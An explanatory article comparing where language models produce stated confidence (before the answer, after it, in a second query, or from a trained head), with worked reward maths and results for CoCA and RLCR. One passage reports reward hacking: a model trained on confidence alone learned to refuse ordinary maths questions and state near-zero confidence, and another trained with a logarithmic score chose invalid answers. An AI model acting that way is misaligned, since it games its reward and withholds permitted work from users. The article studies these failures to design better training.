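# Where language models produce their stated confidence: before the answer, after it, in a second query or from a separate head

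## The four places a confidence can come from, and how it is scored

A large language model answers a question by writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers attach a confidence to an answer, which is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is correct. An application can use this number to decide whether to withhold the answer, pass the question to a stronger model or ask a person.

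Stated confidence should have two properties, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration means that the numbers match how often the answers are right, so about eight in ten answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination means that right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones.

Where the number appears matters because each token can depend only on the text before it. A model that writes 0.8 before it starts work can base that number only on the question, but one that writes it at the end can also use its working and its answer.

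### One question under four designs

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this school trigonometry question among the samples from its training runs: given tan α = 2, calculate (sin α + cos α) / (sin α − 3 cos α). Dividing top and bottom by cos α gives (2 + 1) / (2 − 3), which is −3. The confidence values below are invented for illustration.

Li and colleagues, who work at the University of Science and Technology of China and at Huawei, have the model write its number first. This is before-answer confidence. Their system prompt asks for a value between 0 and 1 inside confidence tags and then the answer, and their user prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final result in a box. A response looks like this:

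```
<confidence>0.85</confidence> Divide the numerator and the
denominator by cos α. This gives (2 + 1)/(2 − 3) = −3.
The final answer is \boxed{-3}.
```

The model still reasons, but the number is already on the page when the reasoning starts.

After-answer confidence reverses the order. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper from MIT, use a format in which the model thinks, answers, discusses its own uncertainty and only then commits to a number:

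```
(reasoning trace, inside a pair of thinking tags)
<answer> -3 </answer>
<analysis> Dividing by cos α is safe, because tan α exists
only when cos α is not zero. I see no other weak step. </analysis>
<confidence> 0.96 </confidence>
```

The analysis block is optional, and other versions of the design go straight from the answer to the number. For models that have never learned to state a confidence, Damani and colleagues append a sentence to the finished output that stops just before the number, and let the model complete it.

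Many readers will have met after-answer confidence through Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, print the system prompt, which asks for three labelled lines in a fixed order:

```
Explanation: Dividing by cos α gives (2 + 1)/(2 − 3).
Answer: -3
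Confidence: 96%
```

A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the answer with the reference and extracts the percentage. It is instructed to record 100 if there is no percentage, so a model that leaves one out is treated as fully certain.

In the second-query design the model first produces an answer in the ordinary way. A new prompt then puts the question and the finished answer in front of it and asks for a verdict. The design goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who named the resulting score P(True). The wording varies from one implementation to the next, but a prompt might run:

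```
Question: Given tan α = 2, calculate
(sin α + cos α)/(sin α − 3 cos α).
Proposed answer: -3
Is the proposed answer true or false?
```

The confidence can be a number that the model writes or, as in P(True), the probability that it assigns to the word "true" as its reply, say 0.93.

A confidence head produces no text. As a language model processes a passage it computes a long list of numbers for every token, its hidden state, and a head is a small trained module that turns this list into a probability. The simplest one that Damani and colleagues test takes the hidden state h from the model's last layer, multiplies it by learned weights w, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

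```
confidence = σ(w · h) = σ(2.75) = 0.94
```

They also try a much larger alternative to the head, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the solution and outputs a probability. This requires training and running two large models instead of one.

Unlike the other designs, a separate head can produce its confidence before or after the answer. Damani and colleagues attach theirs after the answer. Li and colleagues use as a baseline a head that takes only the question as input. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any proposed answer.

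| Design | What produces the number | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Before-answer confidence | the model, as its first tokens | the question |
| After-answer confidence | the model, as its last tokens | the question, the reasoning and the answer |
| Second-query confidence | the model, in reply to a new prompt | the question, the answer and, if the prompt includes it, the reasoning |
| Confidence head | a small trained module | the question alone or the whole response, depending on where it sits |

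### Two probabilities

The right-hand column matters more than it may seem to, because the correct value of the number depends on it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a paper from Cohere Labs, set this out in a short piece of notation. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning trace, ŷ for the answer, and c for correctness, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A number that the model writes before it starts to reason is an estimate of

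P(c = 1 | x)

This is the chance that the model will solve the question. If one ran the model on the same question a thousand times and 600 of the answers came out right, it would be 0.6. The quantity belongs to the model as much as to the question: more training changes it, and so does a different sampling temperature. A number that comes after the answer is an estimate of

P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

The second probability is the chance that the answer already written is right, and it is always relative to some judge. It is the share of answers that turn out right among all those that look equally good to that judge. Once the model has written −3, that answer is either right or wrong, so its probability might seem to be 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues raise this objection in a footnote and reply that a judge with limited information or computing power can still be unsure.

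If a judge uses all its evidence well, its before-answer probability equals the average of its after-answer probabilities over every response the model might give, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. Reading a particular answer can raise or lower the estimate, but these changes average to zero. Li and colleagues call the before-answer question "fundamentally harder", and it must be harder in at least one respect, because the forecaster has less evidence.

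### Rollouts, rewards and targets

Li and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both found that models without special training are badly overconfident in the numbers they give. Both groups therefore train models to state their confidence more accurately, starting from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this method, a model works on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics, and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that this reward favours guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" earns as little as a confident mistake.

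The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the current model writes a group of responses, called rollouts, and each gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and the standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and three of five rollouts are right, the average is 0.6. Each right rollout then scores +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6, or +0.82 and −1.22 after the division. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely, with a limit on the size of each step. If all five rollouts are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

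An extra reward term, −(p − t)², scores the stated confidence, where p is the number the model wrote and t is a target. The group target is the share of the question's rollouts that are correct, which is 0.6 for all five rollouts in the example. The instance target is 1 if the rollout containing the number is correct and 0 if it is not, so it is 1 for three of the five rollouts and 0 for the other two. Damani and colleagues add the instance-target term to the correctness reward and call the method RLCR, while Li and colleagues use the group target.

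Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence stated before the answer should use the group target and confidence stated after it should use the instance target, and they test this pairing in a controlled comparison. Some algebra shows that the two possible mismatches differ in kind. Before the answer, both targets have the same mean, P(c = 1 | x), so the best number to write is the same under either, but the instance target is noisier. On a question with a 0.6 chance of success, the instance target has a variance of 0.24, while the group target over 16 rollouts has a variance of 0.015.

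When the model states its confidence after the answer, the choice of target changes what it learns. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, on a question the model solves 60 percent of the time. The instance target averages 0.3 over such answers. The group target averages about 0.58, because fifteen of the sixteen rollouts used to compute it are other attempts at the question. A model that follows the group target will overrate its weak answers and underrate its strong ones.

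### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Three measures recur in this research, and each is blind to something.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n answers into M bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is their accuracy and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means that stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by five percentage points on average. Humanity's Last Exam uses a similar measure, the square root of the average squared gap, which is never lower than ECE on the same bins.

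A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always writes 0 percent, which has no calibration error. A model that is always right but writes 0 percent has the worst possible error. A more relevant case in practice is a model that always writes its average accuracy. If it is right on 60 percent of questions and always writes 0.6, all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy. Its ECE is then close to 0, even though nobody could use the number to pick out the mistakes.

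The measure that catches this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot of true positive rates against false positive rates. It is easier to think of it as a contest between pairs. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask which has the higher confidence:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_right = p_wrong)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random numbers score 0.5. The constant forecast also scores 0.5, since every pair is a tie. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged even though it ruins the calibration. It also needs a fair number of both right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues' test sets include the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, of which their trained 7-billion-parameter model solves one. Its AUROC there,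 0.40, depends on where the confidence for that one right answer ranks among those for the wrong ones.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and correctness, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

It responds to calibration and discrimination together. To see how, suppose that an answer has a chance r of being right and the model writes q. The expected score is

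r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

The term r(1 − r) is the remaining uncertainty, which the model can't reduce by stating a different number. The term (q − r)² is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when q = r. A scoring rule is called proper when stating the true probability gives the best expected score, as it does here and with the logarithmic score. The plain distance |q − c| is not proper. When r = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected distance of 0.48, while stating 1 lowers it to 0.40, so a model trained to minimize this distance would learn to exaggerate.

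By the same formula, a constant forecast equal to the average accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is a useful baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of fifteen models, uses a baseline of 0.1875, the score for a constant forecast of 0.25 when a quarter of the answers are right. Five of the fifteen models did worse. The human tester in the same study was right 70.5 percent of the time and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for a constant forecast at that accuracy.

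Comparing a model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast also helps identify models in published tables that state nearly the same confidence every time. One of the 30-billion-parameter models that Finlay and colleagues trained, using a simplified version of Li and colleagues' before-answer method, had learned to write roughly the same number whatever the question. Its ECE of 0.023 on held-out mathematics problems looks excellent, but its Brier score is 0.143, and always forecasting its accuracy of 0.828 would score 0.142. Its AUROC is 0.508.

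### How much the answer can add

To see how much a forecaster could gain by waiting for the answer, suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving each of 1,000 questions. Before it answers, the best possible forecast is 0.6 for every question. After it answers, an ideal judge reads the answers and gives 0.9 to the half that look strong and 0.3 to the half that look weak. The average forecast is still 0.6, as it has to be.

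| | Judge gives 0.9 | Judge gives 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 350 | 400 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so each has an ECE of 0. The Brier score of the early forecast is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The judge's is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The judge gives 0.9 to 75 percent of the right answers and 12.5 percent of the wrong ones. A random right answer therefore gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.656, and the same confidence with probability 0.3125. Counting ties as half gives the judge an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for the early forecast.

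The Brier score falls by 0.09, which is the variance of the judge's probabilities. The values 0.9 and 0.3 each lie 0.3 from their mean, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. For any well-calibrated forecaster, the Brier score equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of the forecasts, so more varied forecasts improve the score as long as they stay well calibrated.

Before-answer confidence can discriminate when questions differ in difficulty, which the example ruled out by making them all equally hard. If the model instead has a 0.9 chance of success on 500 of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other 500, a forecaster that can tell the groups apart gets the whole improvement, a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.81, before the model answers. With chances of 0.8 and 0.4, it gets 0.20 and 0.71. How well before-answer confidence can discriminate depends on how much of the variation in success lies between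 questions rather than between attempts at the same question, because differences between attempts can't be seen until the model has answered. A test set that mixes primary-school sums with olympiad problems will therefore make before-answer confidence look better than it would on questions of similar difficulty. Models seem able to use such differences in difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues report that their models predicted P(IK) well, although calibration was worse on new kinds of task.

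The gain of 0.09 is also a ceiling. It belongs to an ideal judge, and a language model that looks at its own answer may see less than the judge does, or see it and report it badly. Here are four ways to forecast the original 1,000 questions:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every time, before the answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.3, after the answer | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
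| 0.99 or 0.8, after the answer, with the same sorting | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 every time, after the answer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The forecaster that states 0.99 or 0.8 separates strong answers from weak ones as well as the ideal judge does. But its Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster that never looked at an answer, because its overconfidence adds more error than the sorting removes.

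The results on Humanity's Last Exam at its release in early 2025 resemble the last row. Every model wrote its percentage after an explanation and an answer. GPT-4o answered 2.7 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 percent. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest calibration error of the eight models that Phan and colleagues list, at 73 percent. If GPT-4o had written 3 percent every time, its calibration error would have been close to zero and its Brier score about 0.026.

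Those models are old now, and some of the gap comes from how the questions were selected. Contributors could submit an exact-match question only if every model on a panel of leading models, including GPT-4o, had failed it. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions chosen because it failed them.

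## Confidence written before the answer: CoCA

In CoCA (Co-optimized Confidence and Answers), a method from Li and colleagues, the model states its confidence before it answers. Training rewards the confidence and the answer separately and applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns.

### One training step

CoCA starts from a GRPO group of G rollouts. Each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0, and each stated confidence s earns the Brier-style reward −(s − p̂)², where p̂ is the group target. CoCA standardises the answer rewards and the confidence rewards separately, so every rollout has two standardised scores, called advantages. It then uses segmented credit assignment, which applies the confidence advantage to the confidence tokens and the answer advantage to the tokens after them.

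Suppose that a group has five rollouts and three are right, so that p̂ is 0.6. The confidences are invented.

| Rollout | Confidence | Answer | Confidence reward | Advantage, confidence tokens | Advantage, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | −0.09 | −1.15 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.6 | wrong | 0 | +1.20 | −1.22 |
| C | 0.8 | right | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.82 |
| D | 0.9 | wrong | −0.09 | −1.15 | −1.22 |
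| E | 0.7 | right | −0.01 | +0.94 | +0.82 |

Rollout B has the best forecast but a wrong answer, so the update makes its stated confidence of 0.6 more likely and its solution less likely. Rollouts A and D both state 0.9, and the update makes that number less likely by the same amount in both, even though A's answer is right. This is fair because the model wrote both numbers before it had an answer to judge.

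If the program instead added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response, the advantages would be +0.73 for A, −1.13 for B and −1.31 for D. The update would then encourage 0.9 in A and discourage it in D, only because their answers earned different rewards. It would also discourage B's 0.6, the best forecast in the group. This noise averages out over many groups, as long as the stated number doesn't affect the answer. But the noise is large, since the answer rewards in this group have a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.04 for the confidence rewards.

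Separate rewards also let the model learn from groups that provide no training signal under plain GRPO. If all five answers are right, the answer advantages are zero, but the confidence target is 1, and the confidences closest to it still get positive advantages. However, if all five rollouts state a confidence of 0.9, the confidence advantages are zero, so the group does nothing to improve calibration, however far 0.9 is from the target.

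### Results on maths, code and factual questions

Li and colleagues trained the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open models from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. They tested them on four maths sets (the school word problems of GSM8K, the competition problems of Math500, and AIME 2024 and 2025), two sets of short programming tasks (MBPP and HumanEval) and two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TriviaQA). The comparison here is with the confidence that two other models state: the model as Alibaba released it, and the same model after RLVR with no reward for confidence. For the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the test sets in each category, the results are:

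| Measure | Model | Maths | Code | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | as released | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| | RLVR only | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| | CoCA | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | as released | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| | RLVR only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| | CoCA | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy (%) | as released | 37.5 | 63.8 | 22.7 |
| | RLVR only, stating a confidence | 42.9 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
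| | RLVR only, answers alone | 46.5 | 69.0 | 26.0 |
| | CoCA | 44.9 | 67.4 | 24.7 |

The model improves on factual questions even though its confidence training contained only mathematics. The other sizes improve too. On maths, ECE falls from 0.77 to 0.09 for the smallest model and from 0.52 to 0.10 for the largest. On factual questions, it falls from 0.72 to 0.09 for the smallest, but only from 0.58 to 0.26 for the largest.

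Li and colleagues tested the RLVR model both stating its own confidence and with outside estimators supplying it, so it has two accuracies. On HumanEval, the 3-billion-parameter model solves 20.1 percent of the tasks when it states a confidence and 70.7 percent when it doesn't. The likeliest cause is the unfamiliar output format, so the higher accuracy is the fairer comparison for CoCA. Measured that way, the 3-billion-parameter CoCA model loses between 1.3 and 1.7 points of accuracy in each category. The 7-billion-parameter model loses 2.3 points on maths and 2.5 on factual questions, but no accuracy on code. The smallest CoCA model scores 46.7 percent on code, below both the RLVR model's 57.2 and the released model's 55.1.

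Averages over so few test sets can hide large differences between them. The 3-billion-parameter model's average ECE on code barely changes because it halves on MBPP, from 0.33 to 0.16, but rises on HumanEval, from 0.27 to 0.39. The CoCA model gets 72.6 percent of HumanEval right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.27 of that 0.39, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.12. Training on maths seems to have lowered the model's stated confidence too far for HumanEval.

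The AUROC of 0.88 on maths also needs care, because it includes a perfect 1.00 on AIME 2025, where the model solved only one of 30 problems. The RLVR model's unusually low 0.34 includes a 0.00 on AIME 2024, where that model also solved only one problem. On GSM8K and Math500, which have far more problems, CoCA scores 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.50 and 0.53 for the released model, so the gain in discrimination is real. Li and colleagues warn that scores on the small, hard sets can vary noticeably with randomness in training and the choice of checkpoint. Their two CoCA runs at 7 billion parameters, which differ in length, solve three and six of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

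The improvement can come both from distinguishing easier questions from harder ones and from simply stating lower confidence. Comparing CoCA with a constant forecast, which always states the model's accuracy on the test set, gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. For the 3-billion-parameter model on Math500, CoCA's Brier score is 0.14 and the constant forecast's is 0.19, so CoCA is clearly using differences between questions. On TriviaQA the scores are nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.25. The 7-billion-parameter model does worse than the constant forecast on both factual sets, with 0.29 against 0.25 on TriviaQA and 0.18 against 0.04 on SimpleQA. The comparison favors the constant forecast, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions beforehand. Still, much of the gain outside mathematics comes from correcting a general overconfidence.

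The choice of training data affects this transfer. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on code, its ECE on factual questions was 0.15 and its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.26 and 0.69 when they trained it on maths. Training Meta's Llama3-8B on maths cut its factual ECE from 0.47 to 0.15. All these tests have answer keys, and the training also needs them to compute the group target. Li and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, and suggest preference feedback or rubric-based graders for tasks such as summarising and open conversation. They have not shown that a confidence trained on these weaker signals would be calibrated.

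### Training accuracy first and confidence second

CoCA trains answers and confidence together from the start. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler schedule that trained for accuracy in the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) and for confidence alone in the second. During the second epoch, the confidence reward rose and the responses became very short.

For the trigonometry question from the previous section, whose answer is −3, the model now gave a confidence of 0.005 and replied that the instruction was unclear. When asked which x makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, where the answer is −2, the model wrote 0.003 and then "I need more context and information to provide a proper answer."

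Both numbers are accurate forecasts. The reward −(s − p̂)² is highest when the forecast s equals the success rate p̂, and a model can make them equal by changing either one. Failing on purpose is much easier than forecasting. A model that refuses every question and states a confidence of 0 receives no penalty. A perfect forecaster that attempts the questions still receives an average penalty of p(1 − p)/G, because the success rate in a group of G attempts varies around the true chance p.

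The comparison within each group doesn't fully prevent this, even though all the rollouts share a target. When a rollout states a lower number than the group's average and its answer fails, the failure pulls the shared target down towards that number, which slightly raises the rollout's reward relative to the others. There is probably also a feedback loop, in which more refusals bring the target closer to 0, this favours low numbers, and a response that opens with a number like 0.005 is more likely to continue with a refusal. Finlay and colleagues keep a reward for right answers in their own method to rule out this kind of solution.

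The experiment is evidence against training confidence in a stage where the answers can change but are not rewarded for being correct. It is weaker evidence about the order of the stages. ReDoubt trains confidence on top of a finished RLVR model, but stops optimising the reasoning during that training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of five baselines.

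*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) provides better evidence for learning the two together. It compares two versions of a separate calibrator with the same architecture and supervision. One learns from responses the model produces during training, and the other from new responses sampled from the finished model. On maths, with equal amounts of data, the first version had lower ECE and higher AUROC in seven of eight settings. Its lead grew when the calibrators moved from maths to factual questions. The second version also needed 14 hours of extra sampling on one GPU.

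### One reward or two

Li and colleagues tested segmented credit assignment by training the 7-billion-parameter model in two half-epoch runs, one with segmented rewards and the other with a joint reward for the whole response.

| Measure | Reward | Maths | Code | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | segmented | 49.9 | 77.5 | 29.0 |
| | joint | 52.8 | 77.4 | 29.2 |
| AUROC | segmented | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
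| | joint | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| ECE | segmented | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| | joint | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | segmented | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| | joint | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On maths, the only domain in the training data, the joint reward does as well as the segmented rewards or better on every measure. It does much worse on code and slightly worse on three of the four measures for factual questions. Li and colleagues conclude that segmented rewards give confidence estimates that generalise better.

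The maths result is weaker than it looks because it depends on the AIME sets. On AIME 2025 the joint model solves four problems and the segmented model solves one, and those three extra problems account for 2.5 points of the joint model's 2.9-point lead in accuracy. On Math500 the segmented model has the better AUROC (0.86 against 0.73) and half the ECE (0.06 against 0.12). On GSM8K the ECEs are equal, and the AUROCs are 0.66 and 0.50.

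On MBPP, GSM8K and HumanEval, the joint model had apparently stopped distinguishing between questions and wrote a confidence close to 1 for every one. A model that always writes 1 has an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. On MBPP, the joint model's AUROC is 0.50, its error rate is 25.7 percent, and its ECE and Brier score are both 0.26. The results on GSM8K and HumanEval follow nearly the same pattern.

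One explanation, from the worked example, is that luck in the answers outweighs the small differences in confidence reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger argument for separation, proving that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the update that most improves calibration. Its method also rewards the two segments separately, but the model states its confidence after the reasoning. On five maths benchmarks, the method cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of plain GRPO.

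This proof carries over poorly to CoCA, however. It assumes that responses with higher confidence are more often right, and the conflict is proportional to the covariance between confidence and correctness across responses to the same question. That covariance should be positive when the model writes its confidence after the answer, because the number can then distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. CoCA's number comes first, so it can't depend on how the attempt turns out. Unless the number itself changes the answer, the covariance and the conflict are both zero. Noise is therefore a better explanation for the joint model's trouble.

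Even with segmented rewards, training can only compare confidence values that the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5 percent of the stated confidences were below 0.5. Suppose a model writes 0.3 once in a hundred responses. A group of 16 rollouts then has about a 15 percent chance of containing a 0.3, so even on questions where 0.3 is the right forecast, it goes unrewarded in most groups. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the push on any confidence value is at most proportional to the probability that the model already gives it.

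They studied confidence stated after the answer, but their argument applies to any number that a model samples as text. To fix this, they add a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, using examples spread evenly over the confidence values. This improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods they tried on Qwen3-8B, including CoCA.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same bunching, and the spread was no wider after training. The paper also points out that a squared penalty discourages variation. On a question with a 0.6 chance of success, a model that alternates between 0.5 and 0.7 gets an average penalty 0.01 higher than one that always writes 0.6. When confidence is written before the answer, this pressure is useful within a single question, because every rollout should get the same forecast. It becomes a problem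 when different questions also get the same forecast, as happened with the 30-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained with a simplified CoCA.

### The model's own ability or the question's difficulty

Li and colleagues interpret the stated confidence as the model's chance of answering correctly at its current point in training. The group target measures this chance, but a model can match the target without any special knowledge of itself. If the same questions are hard for every model, it can judge their difficulty from the wording.

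One way to separate the two is to have another model make the forecast. If it does equally well from the same question, the forecast needs no private knowledge. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generalized Correctness Models* on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. From the question alone, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2 percent accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, because Llama3-70B gets 78.3 percent of MMLU right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

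Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a sharper version of the test on three models, including Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to predict from the question whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own states and others read a different model's. Over whole test sets, reading the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths questions, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong. A probe reading a different model's states could therefore predict that model's success and usually be right about the first model too.

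Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own states now had a consistent but modest advantage on factual questions and none on maths. When the test also included the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible outsider, the advantage for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.015 AUROC on TriviaQA and −0.004 on MATH, the benchmark from which Math500 comes.

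Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, as CoCA did, so these results are closely relevant to CoCA, although reinforcement learning might teach a model to use signals that a simple probe misses. On maths, CoCA's number is most likely an estimate of how hard the question is for models in general, scaled to this model's success rate. The scaling still gives information about the model, since a weaker one would have to write lower numbers for the same questions.

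On factual questions, the stated confidence may partly reflect which facts this particular model has retained from training. Li and colleagues' results for the 3-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. A separate classifier comes close to CoCA on maths (an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.88) but falls well behind on factual questions (0.61 against 0.73). The classifier was trained only on maths questions, however, so poor transfer to trivia could also explain the gap.

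## Confidence written after the reasoning and the answer: RLCR

A model that states its confidence at the end of a response can take account of what it has just written, for instance by giving a low number to a name it half remembers. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues released in July 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains this with a small change to the usual reward. The model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. The whole response then earns

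R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### What the reward favours

Because c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the formula simplifies to R = 2qc − q². The reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

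Now suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right. Its expected reward is

2qp − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Both halves of Damani and colleagues' theorem follow from this line. The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so among answers with correctly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most. An answer with a 0.7 chance earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09. Failing on purpose, as the CoCA model did when only its confidence earned a reward, brings no advantage here, because a refusal with a confidence of 0 earns 0, less than the average for any attempt with some chance of success and a correctly stated confidence.

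The theorem compares answers whose confidence is already correct, but a model's confidence isn't yet correct during training. A better answer still earns more on average when its confidence is wrong, because for any fixed confidence q above 0, the expected reward 2qp − q² rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct.

However, RLCR gives a model little extra reward for improving on hard questions. Under plain RLVR, raising the chance of success by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, when the stated confidence matches the chance of success, raising that chance from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01.

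A larger weight on correctness would help. Damani and colleagues prove a general version of the theorem in which the correctness term has a weight λ. With the squared penalty, the theorem holds whenever λ is at least 1, and RLCR uses exactly 1. If λ were 0.5, an answer with probability p of being correct would have an expected reward of p² − 0.5p when the model states its true confidence. At p = 0.4 that is −0.04, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state zero confidence and receive 0.

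### Why the logarithmic score is riskier

The logarithmic score is also proper, so it might seem to serve equally well. With it, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Stating the true chance is still the best policy for any given answer, and the expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong gets a reward of 0 when the stated confidence is 0, while an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, gets 0.5 − 0.69 on average, or about −0.19. The model therefore gets more reward from a deliberately wrong answer unless it can find an answer with at least a 65 percent chance of being right.

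A larger λ reduces this problem but never removes it. The expected reward still falls as the answer improves whenever p is below 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 0.27 for λ = 1 and 0.007 for λ = 5. No finite λ is large enough for every p, because the logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0, whereas the squared penalty never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues compared training with the logarithmic score and training with the squared score in a guessing game. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then either predicts the next draw or gives an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so it had an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration. When trained with the squared score, it kept guessing, was right 34.4 percent of the time and had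 an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

The collapse didn't happen on real questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, the logarithmic version reached 59.5 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the squared version on both. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The game's prompt also explicitly includes the invalid answer as an option, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have to find that strategy without being given it.

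### Results on HotpotQA

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they left out one or both of the two relevant paragraphs. They tested the model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs and on six other datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Math500, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

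| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | untrained | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | RLVR | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
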